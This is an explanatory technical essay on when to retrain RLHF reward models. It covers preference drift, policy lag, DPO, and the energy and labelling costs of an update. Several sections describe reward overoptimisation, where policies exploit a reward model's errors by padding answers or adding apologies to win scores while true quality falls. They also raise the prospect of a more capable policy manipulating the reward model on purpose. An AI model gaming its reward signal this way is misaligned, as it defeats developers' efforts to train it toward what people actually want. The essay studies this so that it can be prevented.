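# Updating Reward Models Less Often Without Losing Alignment: Responsiveness Against Energy and Compute Cost

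## Reward models, training rounds and what counts as an update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers use it because qualities such as helpfulness are hard to define in a formula but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. People choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their choices and give any answer a numerical score. The language model, called the policy, is then trained to earn higher scores. These scores are used in place of human judgements because a training run needs far more judgements than people could supply.

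A reward model reflects the answers it learned from and the opinions of the people who judged them at the time. The policy keeps changing afterwards, and users' wishes and the developer's rules may change too, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. Retraining the reward model can make them reliable again, but it takes electricity, computing time and human labelling. Developers therefore need to know how long they can wait between updates before the policy's behaviour suffers. Answering this requires a clear definition of "update", because the word can refer to several different jobs.

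### One round of training

A round starts from a policy that has learned to behave like an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate answers people wrote. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the familiar form of the procedure.

A prompt might ask for a summary of a long email. The policy writes two summaries. Summary A mentions the deadline in the email and summary B leaves it out, so a human labeller marks A as better. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up a preference pair. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt to get more pairs from each sitting. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The reward model's data covered 33,000 prompts.

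The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, so that it outputs a single score $r$ instead of the next word. Training ties the scores to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer A, since $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. With a gap of 1, a label in favour of A gives a loss of 0.31 and a label in favour of B gives a loss of 1.31. The label for B moves the scores more because the reward model gave it a lower probability.

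The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The InstructGPT team had to set the zero point themselves, and chose it so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. An old reward model and its replacement may therefore use different scales. A rise in the policy's average score from 2 to 3 when the reward model is updated is not, by itself, evidence of better answers.

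The formula also assumes that each answer has one fixed value, but the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular on complex questions. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. Some of a reward model's error is therefore present from the start, and more frequent retraining on the same kind of data will not remove it.

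In the last step the policy trains against the scores. It writes answers to a stock of prompts (each answer is a rollout), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human judges anything at this stage. The usual objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

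The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ writes to prompts $x$. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, in nats. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. At 2 nats and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, so the move improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than 0.2.

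*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study on Reddit posts, uses the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and to stop them from becoming too unlike those the reward model was trained on. The earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) raises the same concern about the policy leaving the range where the reward model is valid, and a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still justifies the penalty by the risk that a policy will exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty directly affects how long a reward model stays reliable, because a low $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the answers the reward model was trained on before the next update. If the policy moves far enough, its score can keep rising while true quality falls (overoptimisation).

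The round can then begin again, with labellers comparing the new policy's answers. In practice, teams followed this cycle loosely. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning, and the summarisation team kept revising its procedure as it collected labels.

### Four events under one name

A developer who reports an update may have collected new labels, retrained the reward model, retrained the policy, or released a new policy to users. Collecting new labels does not change any model on its own. In the strict sense, a reward model update means retraining the reward model on newly labelled pairs, which changes its scores. Retraining the policy changes its answers, which users see once the policy is released. A full update includes all four steps and the tests before release.

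The InstructGPT team used reward models of 6 billion parameters for policies of up to 175 billion, partly to save compute. At those sizes, retraining the reward model probably takes less compute than retraining the policy, so a developer who halves the number of reward model updates but retrains the policy as often as before may save little compute.

Users do not ordinarily interact with the reward model. The policy answers their prompts, and its weights stay the same until a developer trains it again. If the developer retrained only the reward model, even every night, users would notice no difference.

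The exception is a service that runs the reward model at the time of use. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats this as a way of selecting answers without changing the policy. A service can also run the reward model as a filter that blocks low-scoring answers. In both cases, a new reward model takes effect with the next request, but it can only choose among answers the existing policy can write. The computation moves from training to use, and with N at 16 the service generates sixteen answers for every one it shows. A filter's cut-off needs resetting after each update, because the new scores may be on a different scale.

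Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes one of the four events. It trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model, and Lambert sets out how it follows from the two formulas above. The KL-penalised objective has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the total is one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels out of the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

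$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts a gap of 1 into 73%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy reaches 73% when the preferred answer's log ratio is 10 higher than the rejected answer's.

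An update under DPO means training the policy again on new preference pairs. The pairs can go out of date much as a reward model does, since ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of answers that an older model may have generated. Online versions of DPO use new answers that the current policy generates during training. Those answers must be judged, and if a reward model does this, developers must again decide when to retrain it.

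### Policy lag is a different problem

Papers on large-scale training often use "staleness" to mean that answers came from an older version of the policy, not that the reward model has become less accurate. Rollouts vary widely in length, so processors that finish early stand idle if the trainer waits for a complete batch. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this idle time as the reason for asynchronous training, in which some machines generate answers while others update the policy. The updates then use answers from slightly old policy weights. If the trainer holds version 105 of the policy and an answer came from version 103, the policy lag is two. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes this lag from policy drift, which is how far the policy's word-by-word probabilities have moved in the meantime.

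Lag can slow or destabilise learning. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports experiments that capped how many updates old a rollout could be, and early progress was slower when the cap was higher. *Align and Filter* (2026) adds that the mismatch between the policy and its data also grows with every step the policy takes on the same batch. Developers can give old answers a different weight to compensate, but *COPC* (2026) points out that this leaves an error in the estimate of how much each word helped, which still rests on continuations from the old policy. *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026) uses a blunter remedy and discards any rollout above a maximum lag.

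All of these remedies act on the answers, not the reward model. A stale reward model has lost accuracy since its last training, so it will misjudge even rollouts from the latest policy weights. A training system's tolerance for a lag of eight updates therefore doesn't show how long its reward model will stay accurate. Asynchronous training affects energy use because it puts idle processors to work, but it doesn't change the reward model's update schedule.

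### Responsiveness and sustainability

Responsiveness is how soon the policy's behaviour reflects a change in what people want, or the discovery of a flaw. It is the sum of the delays between the day the developer detects the problem and the day the corrected policy reaches users:

$$T = T_{\text{wait}} + T_{\text{labels}} + T_{\text{reward model}} + T_{\text{policy}} + T_{\text{tests and release}}$$

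A smaller total means a more responsive system. The update schedule affects only the first term, the wait for the next update to begin. If updates start every 12 weeks and problems are detected at random times, the average wait is 6 weeks. If they start every 24 weeks, it is 12 weeks. The total excludes the time before a problem is detected, although users experience it as part of the same delay.

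Labelling can take up much of the total time. In the book's chapter on preference data, Lambert describes a market in which buyers must book labellers for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. A typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If booking takes three weeks, about eight weeks pass before the new labels visibly help, and faster chips would hardly shorten that. A developer may therefore gain more responsiveness by doing without new human labels, where possible, than by training faster.

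In this comparison of update schedules, sustainability covers energy, carbon emissions, computing time and labelling work. These do not convert into one another at fixed rates. The energy used per hour of computing depends on the power draw of the chips and their data centre, and the carbon emitted per unit of energy depends on the local electricity supply. Using a language model instead of people to label answers saves labour but uses more computing. The summarisation study reported about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day) for reinforcement learning on its 6.7-billion-parameter model, and thousands of labeller hours for its training data. An algorithm that needed less computing would have reduced only the GPU-days.

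### How researchers measure alignment quality

Alignment quality is the degree to which the policy's answers match what people want. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "oracular reward" for a theoretical ideal reward that judges every answer correctly. Because no such reward is available in practice, researchers use substitutes.

The most common measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a policy's answers to those of a baseline. It depends on the baseline. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Length also distorts the win rate. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the trained policies wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their preference rate by about 5%. The win rate is also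 only relative, so a preferred answer may still be wrong.

Safety tests check for particular failures, such as invented facts or toxic text. The InstructGPT team conceded that its two truthfulness measures captured only a small part of what truthfulness means. It also stopped asking labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, because they had to speculate too much about how someone would use it. The reward model learned from labellers who put helpfulness first, whereas labellers in the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

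In experiments, researchers often replace human judgments with a gold reward, the score of a larger reward model that they treat as the truth. This lets them check quality at every stage of training with only some extra computing. However, any mistake in the gold model counts as correct, and because its weights stay fixed, its scores don't reflect changes in what people want. Gold-reward experiments can therefore show how a reward model fails as the policy changes, but not how fast human preferences change.

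Agreement with held-out human labels tests the reward model itself, on pairs it did not train on. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in their training group and 69.6% of choices by labellers outside it. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. But an average can hide a consistent bias. The larger summarisation reward model came close to human levels of agreement on news articles (66.5% against 66.9%) but was still biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edit 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

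The age of the test pairs matters more for deciding when to update. The pairs contain answers from earlier policies, and Chaudhari and colleagues warn that reward models give inaccurate scores to inputs unlike those in their training data. Accuracy on an old test set can therefore hold steady for months while the reward model scores the current policy's answers inaccurately.

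## How a reward model goes out of date

A reward model can lose accuracy because the policy starts to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from (policy shift), or because people start to want different answers (preference drift). After policy shift, a developer needs labels on the policy's new answers, whereas after preference drift the developer needs to correct old labels and may not need to generate any new answers. A team that mistakes one for the other can spend its labelling budget and still have an inaccurate reward model.

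### Why errors grow as the policy moves

Suppose the longer answer was usually the better one in the reward model's training pairs, because the short answers left things out. A preference for length would predict those labels well, so the reward model may learn it. The policy then learns to write longer answers, until the extra length is only padding. The reward model is still as accurate as before on the original pairs, but it gives these padded answers high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a similar example and report seeing over-long answers in their other experiments. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

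More labels on the same answers would not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the first policy's answers is an inconsistent estimate for later policies, meaning its error on their answers may remain even with unlimited data. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and training makes it most accurate on the answers that are most common in the data.

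Policy training also makes the reward model's errors more common. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) treats policy shift as a reweighting of answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, the same reweighting from which DPO is derived. If two equally good answers start with the same probability and the reward model overrates one by 0.5, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the overrated answer becomes $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely as the other.

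If one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers had this flaw and all other answers scored equally, training would raise the flawed share to about 1.5%. A test set drawn from the starting policy would probably contain too few flawed answers for anyone to notice. Training also makes underrated answers rarer. Overestimates and underestimates may cancel out on the starting policy's answers, but not on the new policy's, where most errors are overestimates.

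### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of this effect in 2022, using GPT-3 models. Their gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models on the labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against these smaller models, usually with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty, and used the gold model to score the policies during training.

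The smaller reward models' scores kept rising during policy training. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, $d$ is the distance the policy has moved, and the logarithm is natural. The constant $a$ sets how quickly the gain builds up, and $b$ sets how much the reward model's errors reduce it. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed with size.

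The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*} = e^{\,a/b-1}$$

If $a$ is three times $b$, the peak is at a distance of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Squaring that gives a KL divergence of about 55 nats. The gain falls to zero at a distance of $e^{3}$, or about 20, which is roughly 400 nats. The ratio of three is only an illustration, and these results depend heavily on it. Reducing $b$ by 10% would move the peak from 55 nats to about 106.

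The curve is fairly flat near its peak. A policy at $f$ times the peak distance has $f(1-\log f)$ of the maximum gain, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. It keeps 85% of the gain at half the peak distance and 61% at twice the peak distance. If developers are unsure where the peak is, they lose less of the gain by stopping too early than by stopping too late.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of this fall to answers outside the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens, because random error in the scores would not be enough to produce it. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the noise has half the variance of the quality. When answers are chosen by score, every rise of 3 in the score then means a rise of 2 in quality. The gain in quality never turns into a loss, at least when quality and noise are normally distributed.

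Policy shift is better measured by how far the policy has moved than by days, because the formula has no term for time. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A policy that reached the peak after 1,000 steps would have covered about half the distance after 500. A team might run those 1,000 steps in two days and need a new reward model by the end. If it then left the policy unchanged for six months, policy shift would add nothing to the reward model's staleness.

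In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Policy size made little difference to the distance at which the gold score peaked, though they compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

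The fitted constants change with the reward model and its data, so developers need trusted judgements at several distances to fit their own curve. The formula is unreliable for very small movements because its slope becomes infinite at zero. KL divergence isn't a fair way to compare training methods, because a policy can change its wording a great deal without changing its quality. In these experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N sampling to reach the same gain. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and a more capable policy might not follow the same curve.

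### Later tests of the curve

Later research supports the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to DPO and similar methods and measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, and it would put the peak at $a/2b$ instead of $e^{a/b-1}$. An estimate of the peak therefore depends partly on the choice of formula, especially if a team has no measurements past the peak.

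The 2022 experiments also left open how the safe distance depends on the number of labels. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and more data helped after that, but no simple rule described the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$ nats, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

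$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Their theory treats alignment as choosing the best answer from many candidates using past comparisons. A tight KL limit prevents the policy from concentrating on the best candidates, but with a loose limit, the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify them. Once the KL distance $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, moving further brings no gain and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats, to the useful distance. Ten times as many add 2.3 nats, so buying more labels of the same kind is an expensive way to postpone an update.

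Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain as the number of comparisons grew. A rule based on $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, so this test barely distinguishes the two, although the square root fit better for the larger reward models. The tests used best-of-N sampling, up to about 8 nats of KL, and a reweighting of sampled answers, but not reinforcement learning, which uses more KL for the same gain. The rule is a better guide to how slowly the safe distance grows with labels than to where a particular training run should stop.

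Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how long a reward model will last. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then used these judges to train policies with online DPO. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

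In one pair of training runs, the judge and the policy had 4 billion parameters each. The policy trained by the reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. These ratings are Elo scores, calculated from pairwise wins and losses. The gold evaluator was itself a verdict-only model, which may have favoured judges of the same type, and Raychev and colleagues describe a smaller follow-up with a different evaluator as inconclusive. The fall from 803 to 501 is still a clear case of a judge doing well on old answers and failing on the policy's new ones.

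A policy can change without finding answers that the reward model overrates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps against a judge that estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key. The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the judge was slightly too strict but did not get worse. The run was short and the questions had definite answers, so the result is weak evidence about essays or advice. A distance limit is a useful warning, but a developer still has to check the new answers to know whether the reward model has failed.

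### Four kinds of preference drift

A reward model can also become inaccurate when the policy has not changed, for example because public opinion has. People may judge the same answer about diet, policing or nuclear power differently than they did two years earlier. Old labels on those topics then become unreliable, while labels on arithmetic or grammar stay correct. Opinion usually changes without a clear date, so a developer may not notice until someone labels the old pairs again.

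A change in the developer's rules has a known date and scope. For example, a company might decide that its assistant should answer questions about medicine doses directly instead of referring users to a pharmacist, even if public opinion has not changed. Only labels that depend on the changed rule become wrong, and the developer can often find them by searching the prompts.

When users send new kinds of prompts, the old labels remain correct but don't cover the new tasks. If users begin to ask an assistant to book travel, comparisons of email summaries are still valid but provide little information about whether a booking was handled well. As in policy shift, the reward model must score answers unlike its training data. But here the change comes from what users ask, so a KL divergence measured on the old prompts would not detect it.

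Labellers' standards can change while users' wishes stay the same. A contractor may hire new staff, or tired labellers may start choosing whichever answer looks tidier. A reward model trained on the new labels would reflect the labellers' current standards but be less accurate about what users want. In that case, the developer should correct the labelling before retraining the reward model.

### How fast preferences change

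Data on rates of change are scarce. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected some for *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six comparisons were repeated within and across sessions. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

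Part of this is probably noise. The figure combines repeats within one session with repeats several days apart, and someone who answers the same question differently within one session has probably not changed their values. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

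The instability still made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the most stable people. When the researchers trained such a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unstable group increased with time in three of four tests.

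Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, but their choices alone could not show why. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a model should follow their later answers. But they may also have been tired, which would make their earlier answers better. A developer who retrains on the latest labels assumes that people have worked out what matters to them.

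The results suggest that a developer who relabels old pairs first needs to know how often labellers contradict themselves on the same day, because some labels will change even if nobody's wishes have. If labellers contradict themselves on 10% of pairs and disagree with their labels from last year on 12%, there is little sign of drift. Disagreement with last year's labels on 30% of pairs would suggest a good deal of drift. The kidney study can't be used to estimate disagreement over a year, because it lasted days and its participants were members of the public judging hypothetical patients.

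### Training on dated preferences

If preferences do drift, a developer can give recent labels more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose non-stationary DPO, which multiplies the ordinary DPO loss for each pair by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the current time step, $t$ is the step at which someone labelled the pair, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the labels come from steps 1 to 100 and the current step is 101. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a pair from step 100 has a weight of 1, a pair from step 81 has 0.38 and a pair from step 50 has 0.08.

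Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using three kinds of simulated drift. To imitate a change in public opinion, they gradually replaced survey answers from the United States with answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil. They used about 10,000 pairs, selecting answers on which the two countries clearly differed. Non-stationary DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt made little difference.

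For another dataset of 10,000 pairs, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain step and another supplied them afterwards, much as if a company had changed its labellers. Non-stationary DPO's advantage was as high as 20% when the switch came late and nearly all the labels changed, but the two methods performed about the same when 70% or fewer changed. In the third dataset, which had 15,000 training pairs, the labels shifted from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, which resembles a change of rules. Non-stationary DPO was more than 10% more accurate on this dataset when the shift was gradual.

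These gains show that old labels can do harm after a large change, but not how often such changes happen, because the researchers chose the speed and size of the drift. Few developers are likely to see 70% of their labels reversed. The method also reduces the effective amount of training data. With $\gamma$ at 0.95 and 10,000 pairs spread evenly over 100 steps, the total weight is equivalent to only about 2,000 new pairs. That reduction is reasonable if most of the old labels are wrong, but it sacrifices a lot of useful data if most are still correct.

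### Which old labels remain valid

If a developer stops training a policy and then changes a rule, such as the one about medicine doses, the reward model goes out of date even though the policy still writes the same answers to the same prompts. A KL limit would not detect this, because the distance the policy has moved stays the same. If the rule affects 5% of 10,000 labelled pairs, labellers need to judge those 500 pairs again, and the other 9,500 labels remain valid. Reducing the weight of every old label would discard much correct information.

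Relabelling works only if some of the old answers follow the new rule. If both answers in a pair refer the user to a pharmacist, choosing either one can't train the reward model to prefer a direct answer. The developer needs new answers for those prompts, written by people or by a model with new instructions. Training the policy against the corrected reward model will change the policy's answers, which may in turn cause policy shift.

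Now suppose that preferences stay the same while the policy trains quickly. All 10,000 old labels are still correct, but the policy no longer writes summaries much like the ones people compared. Asking people to judge the old pairs again would cost as much as any other labelling and produce the same labels, apart from noise. The developer needs to add comparisons of the policy's current answers or find a way to get more from the old labels. One such way is importance weighting, which gives more weight to the old answers that the current policy is more likely to write. Weighting the labels by age would be a mistake here, because an old label on an answer the policy still writes is as useful as a new one.

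## What one update costs in energy, computing time and labels

A full update costs more than the retraining of the reward model. Its energy use has four parts:

$$E_{\text{update}} = E_{\text{labels}} + E_{\text{reward model}} + E_{\text{policy}} + E_{\text{tests}}$$

The policy term covers generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the policy's weights. Financial costs add up in the same way. Published figures for these terms are rare. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026) reviewed 75 studies in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* and found that energy comparisons between alignment methods "remain scarce". Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) give the most detailed account in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, which adds up the energy used to build Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI.

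### From GPU power to data-centre energy

Morrison and colleagues measured the power of each graphics processor (GPU) at intervals of less than a second. They multiplied it by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network equipment, and by 1.2 to allow for cooling and other losses in the building:

$$E = \text{GPU-hours} \times \text{GPU power} \times 1.74 \times 1.2$$

For example, 2,853 GPU-hours at 600 watts come to 1,712 kWh at the processors and about 3,574 kWh for the data centre.

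The data centre's operator supplied the factor of 1.2, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculated the factor of 1.74 from the specifications of a newer NVIDIA system at full load. Olmo 3 trained on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, some of which spent most of their time waiting. A server's fans and other chips still need power while its GPUs wait, so the calculation probably understates the energy those machines used.

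The energy figures for generating rollouts are also approximate. All four generation runs work out at 600 watts per GPU, which suggests that Morrison and colleagues used the same power estimate for each. If the true figure were 450 watts, generation would use a quarter less energy but still account for the most energy in every run.

### Policy training uses most of the energy

The larger Olmo 3 models have 32 billion parameters. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Think version writes out its reasoning first. The table gives the energy and computing time that Morrison and colleagues report for the final training runs.

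| Stage | Instruct, GPU-hours | Instruct, kWh | Think, GPU-hours | Think, kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 775 | 441 | 661 | 499 |
| Generating rollouts | 2,853 | 3,575 | 68,500 | 85,817 |
| Changing the policy's weights | 2,853 | 768 | 27,400 | 12,148 |
| Total | 6,481 | 4,784 | 96,561 | 98,464 |

The table leaves out 875 kWh of supervised fine-tuning for Instruct, because an update to its preferences would not normally repeat that stage.

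The table has no row for a reward model because no separate reward model training is reported for these runs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reinforcement learning included tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, and tasks it cannot, such as general chat. The team had already trained a 32-billion-parameter model without a reward model, after a change of algorithm described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

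The DPO stage can stand in for the missing row, since it also learns from preference pairs. Both methods process the two answers in a pair and then adjust a model's weights, but DPO also runs the frozen reference model on both answers. By a common rule of thumb, adjusting the weights takes twice as much arithmetic as processing the text. If processing an answer once is one unit of work, training a reward model takes three units per answer and DPO with models of the same size takes four. For the same number of pairs, 441 kWh of DPO would therefore correspond to about 330 kWh of reward model training. The energy used would also depend on the size of the reward model and the number of pairs.

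Even at the full DPO figure, reward model training makes up about 9% of the energy for Instruct and 0.5% for Think. Twelve full updates a year to a model like Instruct would take about 57,400 kWh. Skipping six of the reward model updates while still retraining the policy every month would save about 2,600 kWh, or 5%, whereas skipping six full updates would save half. Most of the saving from a slower schedule therefore comes from training the policy less often.

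Generation uses so much energy because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Think's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the machines updating its weights spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for new rollouts. *CantoneseLLM v2*, a 2026 report on two Cantonese models, shows how much answer length matters. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 81% of the time for one model and 87% for the other. In the first stage, which used much less compute, it took only 37% and 23%.

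Scoring with a reward model would add little to these totals. A reward model can process a whole answer at once, which uses the hardware far more efficiently than generating the answer token by token. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and Instruct's trainer processed about 564 million tokens. If a GPU sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a 32-billion-parameter reward model could score them in about 25 GPU-hours. At 600 watts per GPU, that is about 31 kWh, or less than 1% of the total. The preprint *EcoRL-Sched* reports that scoring stages draw 60–75% less power per GPU than training stages, so the true figure may be lower.

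### The energy of a reward model on its own

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* that all their experiments together used 61.6 kWh. They multiplied 88 hours on one H100 by the processor's maximum rated power of 0.7 kW, and did not meter actual use.

Training took 37 of the 88 hours, evaluating the trained models took 29, and most of the rest went to testing existing models for comparison. Eight training runs on an 8-billion-parameter model took 12 hours in total, so an average run used about 1 kWh. The researchers used DPO and a few runs of supervised fine-tuning to adjust a small set of added weights, which takes less computing than retraining a whole model. They then used the models' answer probabilities as scores.

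The estimate uses rated power, which is more than a GPU usually draws, but it leaves out the rest of the data centre, so the two errors may roughly cancel. Olmo 3's DPO runs drew 272–361 watts per GPU, or about 570–750 watts with the two overhead factors included. A larger omission is the energy used to make the training data. Franzone and colleagues list no computing time for generating the 2,400 candidate answers or for the AI judges that assessed them. One of the models that wrote the answers had 744 billion parameters, far too many for a single H100.

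The 29 hours of evaluation are also one of the few figures available for the testing term. They covered about 20 trained models and up to four benchmarks, so testing one reward model would take much less time. Tests before a public release would take more, because the new policy must generate answers and people may have to read them. The Olmo 3 accounts do not list testing separately, so the totals in the table are probably a little low for a full update.

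### Whether a routine update needs new experiments

The table covers only the runs that produced the final models. It leaves out development, which includes failed runs, searches for good training settings and comparisons of different data. Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours across Olmo 3 (6.85 million of 8.34 million). Its share was 97.1% for DPO and 91–93% for reinforcement learning.

If every update needed experiments in the same proportions, an Instruct update would use about 67,000 kWh instead of 4,784, and a Think update would use about 1.17 million kWh. A routine update should need far fewer experiments, because a team that keeps the same base model, training method and mix of prompts already knows which settings work. The team may still have to adjust the KL penalty to suit the new reward model's scale.

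Some runs will also fail. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports 1,697 GPU-hours of successful reinforcement learning and another 775 of failed attempts, an extra 46%. Adding 46% to Instruct's reinforcement learning would bring an update to about 6,800 kWh. This is a rough estimate, since a team repeating a familiar procedure should have fewer failures than one using it for the first time.

Extra experiments can also reduce the saving from a slower schedule. If a developer replaces four small updates with one large one, they may change the rules, the data and the reward model together, and then need more runs to find out which change caused a problem. The number of experiments depends more on how much the team changes than on how often it updates.

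### What human labels cost

Published prices for human labels range from well under a dollar to several dollars each:

- *Balancing the Budget* (2025) uses $0.50–1.00 per example, from an estimate made in 2021.
- Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, use $1.30. They divided the crowdworker costs of a 2022 project, at least $60,000, by the number of examples it collected. The figure covers labour only.
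- Digital Divide Data, a company that sells labelling, quotes from well under a dollar to several dollars for general comparisons, and substantially more for legal, medical or financial ones.

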